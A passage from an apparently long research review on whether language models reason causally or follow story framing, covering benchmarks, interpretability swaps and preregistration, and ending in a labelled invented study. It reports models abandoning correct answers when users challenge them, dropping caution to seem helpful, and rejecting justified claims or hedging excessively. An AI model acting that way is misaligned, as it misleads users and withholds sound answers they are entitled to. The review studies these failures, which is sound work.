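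The prompt listed a few records from the world and asked for the value of Y if someone set X to a given value. Observational records showed all the variables with nobody interfering, and interventional records showed what happened after someone set X. Xun asked about five values of X and fitted a line through the answers. A clearly rising line counted as the right direction and a clearly falling one as reversed. The three models in the table had the same training, except for the records in their prompts:

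| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The records are noisy, so even a perfect reader would sometimes get the direction wrong. Xun estimates this would happen in 26% of worlds with a single set of records and in 9% after averaging over eight sets, as he did. The four reversals in the last row are therefore about as many as noise would produce.

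Because 18 and 41 come from separately trained models, the gap between them might reflect what each had learned. The more relevant test keeps one model and changes its prompt. When Xun deleted the observational records from the prompts, the model trained on both kinds got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. Its lines rose on average 0.56 times as steeply as they should have, whereas before the deletion they had fallen slightly. When the observational records were kept and the interventional ones doubled, the model got the direction right in only 4 of 8 worlds.

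Larger tests on the same model support the same conclusion. The model got 31 of 37 worlds right with one observational record in the prompt, 22 with two and 17 with four. In another comparison, it got 16 of 33 right with four genuine observational records and 25 with four records full of zeros, so the extra length of the prompt was not the main problem. Xun concludes that the model's weights contain the ability and the context determines whether the model uses it.

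The result has another possible explanation, because raising X raised Y in every training and test world. A model that always answered "up" would have scored 50 out of 50. Deleting the observational records may have brought out that habit as well as an ability to read the interventional ones. Xun found the habit when he converted CLadder problems into the same format. In 27 worlds where X lowered Y, the model trained on interventional records got the direction wrong 24 times, and the model trained on both kinds got it wrong 25 times.

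He then retrained both models on worlds where the effect could go either way. The interventional-only model learned to tell the direction of the effect in worlds like those it had trained on, with lines 0.74 times as steep as they should be. The model trained on both interventional and observational records stayed flat, at −0.06, which gave no sign that the observational records were suppressing an ability it had. On the CLadder worlds, the retrained models still leaned towards "up".

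Xun also trained versions with 0.93 billion parameters. The one trained on both kinds of record reversed the direction in 14 of 44 worlds, compared with 3 of 50 for the one trained only on interventional records. But the first got the direction right in 27% of worlds and the second in 28%, so at this size, training on interventional evidence alone mostly replaced reversed answers with flat ones. Even the larger version is far smaller than commercial language models and wasn't trained on natural language. The experiment therefore shows that misleading evidence *can* suppress the use of better evidence, but not how often this happens in systems that people use.

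The medicine items allow a version of this test without the "always up" problem. The researcher states the recovery rates of takers and non-takers in some prompts and omits them in others. In the original problem, the rates suggest "no" when the correct answer is "yes". In the reversed problem, where most takers are mildly ill, the rates are 70% for takers and 50% for non-takers, which suggests "yes" when the correct answer is "no". If omitting the rates brings out an ability, "yes" answers should increase on the original problem and decrease on the reversed one.

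### Giving the model room to reason

Step-by-step reasoning, also called *chain of thought*, has worked best of the four changes on the tasks described so far. It sharply reduced the content effect in Bertolazzi and colleagues' syllogisms, but it does not reliably solve the problem. DeepSeek-R1 still lost accuracy after renaming, and GPT-4o sometimes recognised the prisoner's dilemma while reasoning and misread the altered rules.

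Dettki and colleagues measured how reasoning affected language models' answers to their 11 questions about two independent causes of one effect. They compared the models with 48 university students from an earlier experiment, using stories about economics, sociology and the weather. Each question gave some of the facts and asked for the probability of another on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, one asked how likely one cause was, given that the effect and the other cause were present.

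Because the questions have no single right answer, they asked whether one causal model could account for all 11 judgments. The model they fitted, a *leaky noisy-OR*, gives the probability of the effect E as

P(E = 1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b) · (1 − m₁)^C₁ · (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 when their cause is present and 0 when it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the causes' strengths, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. The effect is absent only if every cause present fails to produce it. If b is 0.1 and both strengths are 0.8, the probability of the effect is 0.10 with neither cause, 0.82 with one and 0.96 with both.

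The same numbers also determine how likely each cause is, given the effect. Suppose each cause is present half the time and the effect has occurred. If the second cause is absent, the first is 89% likely. If the second is present, it already explains the effect, and the probability of the first drops to 54%. This drop is called *explaining away*. It was only about 10 points in the students' judgments and much larger in those of most of the language models. Unlike most of the models, the students also tended to treat one cause as evidence for the other when they knew nothing about the effect, although the story said that the causes were independent.

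Dettki and colleagues fitted the formula's strengths to each model's answers. They then left out each of the 11 questions in turn, refitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the missing answer. These predictions were more accurate when the models reasoned before answering, and the improvement was largest when the prompt contained irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of judgments in all eight combinations of names, irrelevant text and reasoning. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied much more when it answered directly, but became far more consistent when it reasoned first.

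A good fit, like a passed coherence test, shows that the answers could all come from one causal model. It doesn't show that the language model arrived at that causal model unaided, because the prompt practically describes the formula by stating that each cause can independently bring about the effect. The causal model could also fit well in every condition but with different causal strengths in each, so the similarity of Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments across conditions is stronger evidence of stability than the fit. The students saw only the original stories, so nobody knows how much random names or irrelevant text would have affected their judgments.

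Flash-Lite's improvement could mean that it had a usable causal model but didn't apply it when answering directly. Or writing out the steps may have let it complete a calculation it couldn't otherwise do. Very easy questions help to distinguish these explanations. To tell whether a severely ill patient is more likely to recover with the medicine, a model only has to compare 0.4 with 0.3. If it can do that directly when the story is about brells, but has to reason first when the story is about fumes, the reasoning probably didn't help by adding capacity for calculation.

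### Caution that returns on request

Sometimes a model should withhold a causal conclusion. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether four models current in May 2026 would do so. In the six scenarios, companies adopted AI tools and then reported changes such as faster report-writing or fewer meetings. No scenario included evidence good enough to show that the tools caused the changes. In an academic prompt, Okumura asked the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", and in a practical prompt, asked for advice the way a manager might. A reply counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or the lack of a control group.

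In a second experiment, Okumura followed each reply to a practical prompt with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The table gives the share of cautious replies, out of 60 for each entry:

| Model | Academic prompt | Practical prompt | After the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
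| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Okumura infers that the models are able to express caution but that the wish to be helpful suppresses it. The last column shows that they can name the relevant problems without being given a list. The drop between the first two columns is much less informative, because five of the six practical prompts left out the data. In the scenario about meetings, the academic prompt described a department that used AI agents, held fewer meetings and completed more tasks. The practical prompt described only a company that wanted to adopt such agents and asked where to start, so it contained no correlation for the model to be cautious about.

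The sixth practical prompt kept its figure of a 40% cut in the time spent writing reports, and asked how the company should judge whether to adopt the tool. Of the 40 replies, 34 were cautious. Okumura points out that this prompt also asked a more open question, so the effects of the missing data and the pressure to recommend something can't be separated. A better test would put the same data in both prompts and vary only the request.

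The request to reconsider repeats the phrase that defined the academic condition, so it may have cued the kind of answer that the test scored as correct. Okumura did not try a neutral request such as "Please think about it again". None of the scenarios included good evidence, such as a randomised trial, so a model that responded to the word "causal" by doubting every claim would have scored 100%.

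Models can also be too sceptical. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) introduced CausalT3, a set of 454 short cases drawn from the larger benchmark described in *CausalT5K* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). The first part of CausalT3 contains 50 justified causal claims and 50 unjustified ones. All five models rejected at least 96% of the unjustified claims, so Claude 3.5 Haiku would have looked like a careful reasoner if tested only on those. But it accepted only 40% of the justified claims, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 60%, compared with 90% for GPT-5.2 and 100% for GPT-4 Turbo.

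On 304 cases about interventions, Chang also tested how models respond to pressure. His introduction reports that social pressure, where the user argues for the wrong answer, reversed many judgments, but his results section describes its effect as near zero for most models. Challenging the answer whether or not it was right, with words like "I suspect you are wrong, rethink", had a much larger effect:

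| Model | Accuracy before | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 13% | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 38% | 33% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 75% | 100% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82% | 76% | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 21% | 100% | 87% |

When challenged, Sonnet corrected all of its roughly ten wrong answers, but it also abandoned three quarters of its right ones. If the test had challenged only the wrong answers, it would have seemed to bring out a hidden ability. Okumura's recovery figures lack this comparison, because none of his scenarios justified a causal claim that a model could wrongly abandon. Any elicitation that asks a model to think again needs to include items it first answered correctly.

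Caution is also hard to score when a problem omits information needed to answer it. Counterfactual questions often can't be answered without the equations, as the severely ill patient showed, and "conditional" is then the correct answer. On CausalT3's counterfactual cases, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92% of the time and rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, while GPT-4 Turbo rejected 75%. Chang calls GPT-5.2's behaviour paralysis, but his error breakdown classes only 15% of its answers as excessive hedging and 59.5% as correct, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

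Okumura's four models are the newest in any of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested one Llama 3 model, Xun trained his own, and the strongest model Dettki and colleagues single out is Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their results therefore do not establish how the reasoning models of 2026 respond to an instruction to ignore prior knowledge, to the removal of misleading evidence or to a longer chain of thought. According to He and colleagues, some recent frontier models come close to a perfect score on CLadder, so these models plainly have much of the ability it tests. Researchers will need harder problems to find out whether the frame still affects them, because a small frame weight barely shows when the structure is easy for the model.

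### Whether a written chain of reasoning counts

A model that reasons first may write out the causal structure of the medicine problem, calculate 0.65 and 0.55, and answer "yes". The definition of stable causal abstraction does not require the computation to happen inside the network before the first word appears. If the model writes the same variables, arrows and sums for the medicine, the fumes and the brells, and its answers follow from them, then the model together with its written working meets the definition.

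However, the written working has to determine the answer, and sometimes it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues show a cipher problem in which Llama 3 decoded all seven letters correctly, i-n-f-i-d-e-l, and then answered "infield". Chang describes the same thing in pilot experiments with causal problems, where a model would write that severity confounded the relationship and then label the causal claim valid. He does not say how often this happened.

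To detect such cases, Chang uses a second model as a judge. The judge isn't given the right answer and checks only whether the reasoning is consistent and supports the label. If the reasoning fails either check, the first model has to try again, up to five times. Chang reports that this improved performance on the counterfactual cases. But the procedure is a poor test of unused ability, because it adds more than the judge's criticism. It also tells the model to be highly skeptical and then requires it to list any confounders and sketch the causal graph, and these instructions may supply the structure. Chang acknowledges that he did not test these parts separately.

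Consistency is also not enough, because a model can write reasoning that leads to the answer it was going to give anyway. On the fumes item, it might copy 0.9 from the table as 0.6, calculate that the fumes do harm (0.50 against 0.55), and reach the expected conclusion without contradiction. Checking the copied numbers and arrows against the record of the problem would reveal the error. If such errors favour the answer that the frame suggests, the frame is still influencing the result through the reasoning.

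A more direct test is to edit the model's reasoning. The researcher stops the model just before its final answer, swaps the two calculated recovery rates, and lets it finish. If the answer depends on the calculation, it should change from "yes" to "no". If it changes in the invented-word frame but not in the medicine frame, the model is probably basing its medicine answer on the cover story. The model might also correct the swap, so the researcher should read the continuation as well as the answer.

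If a model passes these tests with reasoning switched on, the result applies only to that setting. The same model may rely on the frame when it has to reply in one word, as many of the experiments on renaming and framing required. In that case, a hospital that used it for quick answers would get answers that depend on the frame, even if the model does better when it can reason first.

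## What behavioural tests leave open

A model could pass every test described so far. It might answer the medicine, fumes and brell versions alike, change its answer when the structure is reversed, and write out working that determines the answer. A sceptic could still maintain that it has no causal model, only a huge stock of rules such as "if the prompt contains these numbers in this order, answer yes". The argument has four steps:

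1. Any test contains a finite number of items.
2. For any finite set of items, some collection of content-specific rules gives the same answers as a causal model. At worst, the collection needs one rule per item.
3. If two accounts predict the same answer to every item, the answers give no reason to prefer either.
4. So no behavioural test can give a reason to prefer stable causal abstraction to a collection of rules.

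When evidence fits more than one theory, philosophers call this *underdetermination*. In 1981, Ned Block described the classic example, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to type next. It would converse as well as a person, but Block concluded that it would have no intelligence of its own.

The first two premises are hard to deny. The third is weaker than it looks, because the sceptic can write the rules after seeing the answers. Rules written afterwards can match any set of answers, including wrong ones, so a match is no evidence that the model uses them. The rules a model uses must exist before the test, and they may fail on items written after the model was trained.

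### Why fresh items help

The medicine problem has seven probabilities. If a program draws each one at random from 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, it can produce 99⁷ different problems, or about 93 trillion, without changing the wording of the story. A table with a billion stored answers would cover about one problem in 93,000, and the rest of the answers would have to be guessed.

A shortcut is a more realistic alternative explanation than a table. A model might compare the recovery rates of severely ill patients only and ignore everyone else. On randomly drawn problems, this gives the right answer 75% of the time, because the severely ill group decides the overall result in half of the problems, and in the other half its result matches the other group's half the time. A model using this shortcut would have about a 0.3% chance of getting 20 such problems right. A researcher who suspects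 this shortcut can test for it better by choosing problems on which it fails, such as the earlier one in which the medicine helps severely ill patients but lowers the overall recovery rate.

The sceptic can add more shortcuts to cover these failures. But the shortest rule that is right on all 93 trillion problems is the calculation itself, which weights the gain in each group by the group's size. A model that takes the probabilities from the prompt and applies this rule in every frame meets the definition of stable causal abstraction for this family of problems, so the two accounts no longer differ for that model.

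A second method also gives 0.65. It divides the share of all patients who are severely ill, took the medicine and recovered (0.16) by the chance that a severely ill patient takes the medicine (0.8), then adds the same ratio for mildly ill patients (0.09 / 0.2). The two methods always agree, so no set of yes/no answers can show which one a model uses.

A test with new numbers may also reuse a familiar causal structure. A model may have learned a formula for problems with one confounder and still fail on a problem with four variables. The test therefore has to randomly vary the causal graph as well as the numbers. Even if a model passes, the simplicity of the causal account is a reason to prefer it but doesn't prove it. A network with hundreds of billions of parameters has room for a great many partial rules, and training does not necessarily favour the method that people would find shortest.

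### A theorem about robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

The agent in the theorem sees some facts, makes a decision and receives a payoff. The changes are *local interventions*, which alter one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing or flipping its value. The theorem also uses mixtures, which apply an intervention in only a share of cases. The agent knows which change has occurred but gets no further training. Its *regret* is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible.

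A bet on the medicine problem shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose everyone takes the medicine, and an agent wins one point for correctly predicting whether a patient recovers. The recovery rate is 65%, so the agent should bet on recovery. We then tell the agent that something will prevent recovery in a randomly chosen share r of cases. This lowers the rate to 0.65 × (1 − r), and a perfect bettor changes its bet when r passes 23%, because the rate is then below one half. If nobody takes the medicine, the initial rate is 55% and the bettor switches at 9%. An observer who sees only these two switching points can calculate both initial recovery rates, and therefore the medicine's effect.

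Richens and Everitt's proof generalises this idea. An observer tries many mixtures, finds those at which the best decision changes, and uses them to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the payoff. If the agent is slightly imperfect, so is the reconstruction. A bettor with a regret of up to 0.02 might switch anywhere between 22% and 25%, so the observer could place the recovery rate only between 0.64 and 0.66. While the regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to keep regret low.

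The result depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The decision doesn't affect the environment | A doctor choosing a treatment, as opposed to someone predicting the outcome |
| The best decision depends on how the environment behaves | Tasks in which one choice is always best |
| The environment isn't finely tuned | Rare cases such as a variable that changes the spread of outcomes but never the average |
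| Regret is low under every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable | Agents that cope with only some changes |

Richens and Everitt expect that the first assumption can be dropped, since it mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes that extension. The last assumption matters most here. No finite test can establish it, and many of the models in earlier sections changed their answers after much milder edits. Richens and Everitt still expect agents robust to fewer changes to reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full model.

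The theorem also shows that someone could reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions, but not how the agent makes those decisions. Someone could also reconstruct the model from a vast table listing the best bet for every announced change, so the theorem doesn't refute Block's example. Another difference is that the agent has learned about its environment before the changes occur, whereas the medicine prompt supplies the causal structure in full.

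The proof suggests a behavioural test in which a researcher asks a language model to bet, varies r, and calculates the probabilities implied by the model's switching points. If these are 0.65 and 0.55 for the medicine, the fumes and the brells, the model has used the same quantities in every frame. That result is more informative than three identical "yes" answers.

### Competence and performance

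A failed test also leaves open whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or only failed to use it. Linguists distinguish competence, the knowledge of a language that underlies its use, from performance, the use itself (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023, *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*). A fluent speaker who says "the chickens crosses the road" when tired still knows how to match a verb to its subject.

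Studdiford and Lupyan describe a case from Lupyan's earlier research. People who can correctly state how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistake 798 for an odd number. Many who get it right still say that 798 is "less even" than 400. These people know the rule, but how the number looks affects how they apply it.

An inconsistent model might likewise have an ability that it uses only sometimes. Studdiford and Lupyan cite Firestone (2020) on people and Hu and Frank (2024) on language models for this possibility.

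This defence could excuse any failure as a lapse in performance, so anyone who claims competence needs to specify when the ability should appear, such as when the model has room to reason or when the prompt omits a misleading statistic. If the ability doesn't appear then, the claim loses support. They also need to allow for the opposite possibility, which Studdiford and Lupyan mention, that consistent, apparently abstract behaviour could come from mechanisms that respond to content.

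### How people compare

Studdiford and Lupyan's main experiment tests an assumption behind much of this debate, that people reason from abstract models while language models match patterns. In January 2025 they recruited people online, and 142 passed their checks. Each answered 55 questions from a set of 433 about everyday scenes, choosing between two ways to fill a blank. In some questions they chose the outcome of an action, and in others its cause. Forty-six language models, 42 of them with open weights, answered the same questions.

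People averaged 71% accuracy. The best open-weight model, gemma-4-31b, did about as well, while GPT-5.2 reached 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. But these two matched people's pattern of errors less closely than weaker models did. The closest match was gemma-4-12b, which got 61% right. Across the 22 combinations of question category and format, its preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy.

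Both people and models tended to expect actions to have effects. People were right 92% of the time when an action changed an object's state, as when Ali pours water into an empty cup, but 79% of the time when it did not, as when he fills the sink while the empty glass is on the table. For changes of position, the figures were 88% and 70%.

A second set of 96 questions kept the scene fixed and changed only the object. One scene was "The coffee is on the table. Ali turns on the stove", after which the coffee gets either warmer or colder. When the object was coffee, 79% of people chose the intended answer, "colder", but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. In another scene, Ali knocks over an empty container, and people were about twice as likely to say this made the table wet when the container was a teapot as when it was a jar. The item-by-item correlation between people and gemma-4-12b was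 lower here, at 0.40.

The retest mentioned earlier suggests that the errors weren't guesses, but the paper's account of it is not entirely clear. The paper gives the group size as 70 in one place and 49 in another. It also describes repeating only the questions people had got wrong, yet reports a comparison with questions they had first got right, some of which would also have to be repeated.

### Are the intended answers right?

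Consistency rules out guessing, but people may still be answering from a sensible reading that differs from the researchers'. The stew question doesn't give the starting temperature or offer "stays the same" as an answer. Coffee on a table has usually just been poured, so it cools. Stew beside a stove that someone has just lit may be cold and about to go on the heat. Stew on a table won't get warmer just because a nearby stove is on, but "colder" is also wrong if the stew came from the fridge. The large gap between coffee and stew shows that the object changes people's answers, but not that it should be irrelevant.

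A few printed items seem to have the wrong answer marked as correct:

- A painting to Ali's left moves left. The key has it ending up on his right, although the matching item, with a painting on his right that moves right, has it staying there.
- Ali holds a tennis ball, and a ping-pong ball is on the floor. For the ping-pong ball to get closer to the tennis ball, the key has Ali drop it instead of picking it up.
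- Milwaukee is south of Mark, who goes west. He must now be northwest of the city, but the options are northeast and southeast.

Such items lower people's measured accuracy. They can also make people and models look more alike, because both lose marks for the same sensible answer. On the ping-pong ball item, for example, only 20% of people chose the keyed answer, and gemma-3-27b also preferred the other one.

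Faulty items probably account for a small part of the errors. If the key were wrong for one question in twenty, and people scored 25% on those questions instead of 75%, correcting it would raise their average by 2.5 points, to about 74%. Other items leave little room for dispute. A box to the east of Ali is still to the east after he turns around, but only 36% of people said so. (The paper prints selected items with extreme scores, so they don't show how common the faults are among all 433.)

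Most people sometimes give different answers to two versions of the same problem, so doing this doesn't prove that a system can't reason. But a model's agreement with people doesn't show that its answers are correct, since it learned from text that people wrote and may have picked up the same expectations. A hospital that asks whether a medicine works needs the right answer, even if the model's mistakes are also common among patients.

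### Content and abstraction inside the models

With open-weight models, researchers can examine what produces the answers. Studdiford and Lupyan looked at *attention heads*, components that pass information from one position in the text to another. They started with an ordinary prompt, such as one in which the painting is north of Ali. They then wrote three variants that changed the relation and the right answer ("south of Ali") and three that changed only the object ("the mountain is north of Ali").

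They then *patched* each head by replacing its output on the original prompt with its output on a variant, and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers shifted. They classed heads that had more effect when the object changed as content-sensitive and heads that had more effect when the relation changed as abstraction-sensitive, and found both kinds.

In gemma-4-12b, the activity of the content-sensitive heads better predicted which questions people got right. With at least six heads of each kind, it explained 6 to 11 percentage points more of the variation in people's accuracy. After controlling for question type and simple wording statistics, the advantage was at most about 5 points.

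Next, they removed heads by setting their output to zero. Removing content-sensitive heads lowered the model's correlation with people by about 0.20 more, on average, than removing the same number of abstraction-sensitive heads. Across 15 models, the difference was about 0.14. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced gemma-4-12b's resemblance to people less than removing random heads did.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models answer like people because they match patterns, and that everyday causal reasoning in both relies heavily on pattern matching. They found heads that respond to abstract structure, so they do not conclude that language models lack abstract world models. They also don't deny that people can form such models, since someone who gets the painting example wrong can step back and see the mistake. They draw no strong conclusion about the more accurate proprietary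 models because they couldn't inspect them.

There is good evidence that content-sensitive heads play a role in making models resemble people, but it is less certain that they matter more than abstraction-sensitive heads for answering correctly. Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads lowered the preference for the right answer by only about 0.27 logits more than removing abstraction-sensitive heads did, while a model's preference on a single question could exceed 10 logits.

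The content-sensitive heads also tended to be in earlier layers, where removing them can affect all later layers. A fairer control would remove random heads from the same layers. Everyday scenes also require some sensitivity to content, since a model has to distinguish a glass from a book to predict which will break when dropped. The medicine items are better suited to this kind of study because their numbers determine the answer regardless of the story.

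### Swapping one variable

Patching can also test a specific causal model, as in the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers. In the medicine problem, the quantities to swap are the recovery rate if everyone took the medicine and the rate if nobody did.

To test for them, take the original problem and a second one in which every recovery rate is 20 points lower:

| | Everyone treated | Nobody treated | Does the medicine raise recovery? |
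|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 0.65 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Second prompt | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |
| First prompt, with "everyone treated" taken from the second | 0.45 | 0.55 | No |

The model should answer "yes" to each prompt by itself but "no" after the swap. This makes the test demanding, because the swap can't produce a "no" just by carrying over the second prompt's finished answer, which is "yes".

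The same test can compare frames. The researcher finds the state for "everyone treated" in medicine prompts, then replaces its value in a medicine prompt with the value from a fumes prompt. If the answer still changes as predicted, the network represents the quantity in the same form in both stories. Prompts and answers alone can't show this, because a network with separate mechanisms for the two stories could still give identical answers. Repeating the swap on many pairs gives the *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps followed by the predicted answer.

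Davies and colleagues build a measure of competence on a related idea. A task has some properties that determine the right answer and others that merely tend to accompany it. Their score is

competence = average similarity between M(x | do(z)) and G(x | do(z))

where M is the language model's answer to input x, G is the answer from the correct causal model of the task, and do(z) sets one or more of the properties to chosen values. A score of 1 means that the model always responds to these changes as it should. For the medicine problem, altering the internal representation of the drug's effect should change the answer, and altering the representation of "medicine" as opposed to "fumes" should not.

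To change a property, they first train a small program, called a *probe*, to read it from the model's internal state. They then adjust the state until the probe reads a different value, and let the model continue from there. Their case study used BERT and RoBERTa, two early and fairly small language models, on 14 tasks about word meanings, each testing a different relation. In one, the model had to fill the gap in "A laser is a … which creates coherent light" with "device". They treat a large response to changes in the relation being tested as a sign of competence, and a large response to changes in the other 13 as a sign that competence is lacking.

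Davies and colleagues report that this explains important differences in behaviour across the tasks. But the 13 other relations may be relevant. For example, what a laser is used for is evidence that it is a device. The nudge might also change the probe's output without changing the information that the model uses. Numerical causal problems would avoid the first difficulty, because the prompt determines which information is relevant. They would not avoid the second.

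### When the mapping does the work

To run a swap test, researchers must locate the variable inside the network. A variable is rarely confined to a few dedicated neurons, so they learn an *alignment map*, which re-expresses the activity of a whole layer in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back. In most studies the map is linear, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones.

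The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without it, a sufficiently complex map can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, these are that different inputs lead to different internal states and that the later layers can produce every possible answer.

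Suppose that a network with random weights turns each of 1,000 medicine prompts into a different string of numbers, so that the string identifies the prompt. A flexible enough map can use the string to assign the prompt the coordinate 0.65 for "everyone treated" and, after a swap, select an internal state that leads to the answer "no". Every swap then succeeds, but the map has done the calculation. It works like Block's table, except that the table is in the researcher's tool instead of the model.

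Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in practice. One of their tasks is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With a non-linear map, language models with random weights, which can't do this task, reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. So a perfect score doesn't by itself show that a network implements the algorithm, or even that it can solve the problem.

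Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they don't always. A strict limit on the map may hide a causal model that the network does implement, while a looser limit may produce false positives. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance these risks. They found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so the map's complexity gives some information about what the network has learned.

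Several precautions would make a positive result on the medicine problem more credible. The researcher should choose the form of the map in advance and run the same procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy scores as well, the result is not evidence about what the network learned. The researcher should also check that a map trained only on medicine prompts works on fumes prompts, and try to fit a rival algorithm that answers from the story and ignores the numbers. If both algorithms fit equally well, the result doesn't favour either.

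Internal tests also don't replace behavioural ones. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of probes that test whether a model represents a statement as true. One such probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth. They add that a probe can hardly distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for some purpose. Telling them apart requires observing how the state affects behaviour as the context changes.

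The fumes item calls for this kind of acceptance. A good model should treat the claim that solvent fumes clear the lungs as true within the exercise, without believing it. If a probe found no sign of belief, that would not be evidence that the model's calculation was wrong. The researcher could instead ask the model to solve the problem and then, in a new conversation, ask whether a worker in a real factory should wear a mask. The model should answer the first question as if the fumes help, because the problem stipulates it, and the second by saying that the worker should wear a mask.

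## A worked study and a standard of evidence

This study, its three models and all their results are invented. It uses the crossed design, with 400 items for each combination of causal structure (original or reversed) and frame (a story suggesting that X raises Y, or one suggesting that X lowers it). Every item has one confounder and asks whether making X happen would raise the probability of Y.

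The 1,600 items combine 40 stories with 20 sets of numbers. Half the stories resemble the medicine story and half resemble the fumes story. The researchers wrote their prompts using ten other stories and kept these 40 unseen until the test. They accepted a story only if all three models answered "yes" at least 80% or at most 20% of the time when asked the question without the numbers. Each model answers every item twice, first in one word and then, in a fresh conversation, after writing out its reasoning. It also answers matched paraphrases that keep the story.

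The number of stories matters as much as the number of items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for calculating in advance the smallest difference between two models that a test can reliably detect, and similar reasoning applies to stories. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" vary with a standard deviation of 1 among stories that suggest the same answer. With 20 stories on each side, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.9 between the sides. With five on each side, the difference would have to be about 1.8.

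### What to fix in advance

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check.

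Preregistration, publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data, limits this freedom. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubted that it helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a wanted result and harder for readers to notice the search. A researcher could still search first and then register the version that worked, so her template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand.

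The plan for this study lists the exact items, prompts, model versions and settings. If a reply is unusable, the plan has the researchers rerun the prompt once and count a second failure as wrong. Counting these failures as wrong instead of dropping them can change the measured accuracy a lot. For example, a model that gets 480 of 800 conflict items right and gives no usable answer to 160 has an accuracy of 60% if those 160 count as wrong and 75% if the researchers drop them.

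The plan then states the direction each account predicts: more "yes" answers for medicine-like stories under prompt-prior reliance, and answers that change only with the structure under stable causal abstraction. The researchers also write down the conclusion they will draw from each possible result, using the weights from the formula for a model that uses both structure and frame:

| Result, using 95% intervals | Conclusion | Counts against |
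|---|---|---|
| Frame weight above 0.25 and above the structure weight | The model mainly follows the frame | Stable causal abstraction |
| Frame weight above 0.25 but below the structure weight | The model uses the structure, but the frame also moves its answers | Both accounts in their pure form |
| Frame weight between −0.25 and 0.25, structure weight above 0.5 | The frame has no material effect | Prompt-prior reliance |
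| Anything else, or a failed control | Neither account is preferred | Neither |

*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) follows a similar rule. It specifies beforehand what claim to make for each outcome, including failure, and forbids lowering a threshold after seeing the data. All three of its first-stage criteria failed, and the failures determined what the next stage tested.

The limit of 0.25 is an *equivalence bound*, the largest effect the researchers will treat as negligible. For a model that would otherwise be right 73% of the time, a frame weight of 0.25 means 78% accuracy on congruent items and 68% on conflict items. Without a bound, a small study that found no significant effect could be mistaken for evidence that there is no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also uses equivalence tests, along with a null test, which compares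 two samples from the same model and should find no difference.

A stricter safeguard is to preregister the test for a model that hasn't been released yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, studied two tasks with no real effect to find. One was detecting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. In about 73% of cases, a prompt or setting that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next model released. On the other task, at least 53 answers out of 100 in the wanted direction counted as an effect. A model that guessed would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so many of the failures to carry over on that task could be chance. The safeguard suits claims about language models in general, but a claim about one model needs to be tested on new stories instead, because the next model may really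 behave differently.

### Estimating the weights

These are the invented results for one-word answers, with 95% intervals in brackets. Each accuracy is based on 800 items.

| Model | Congruent items | Conflict items | Structure weight | Frame weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
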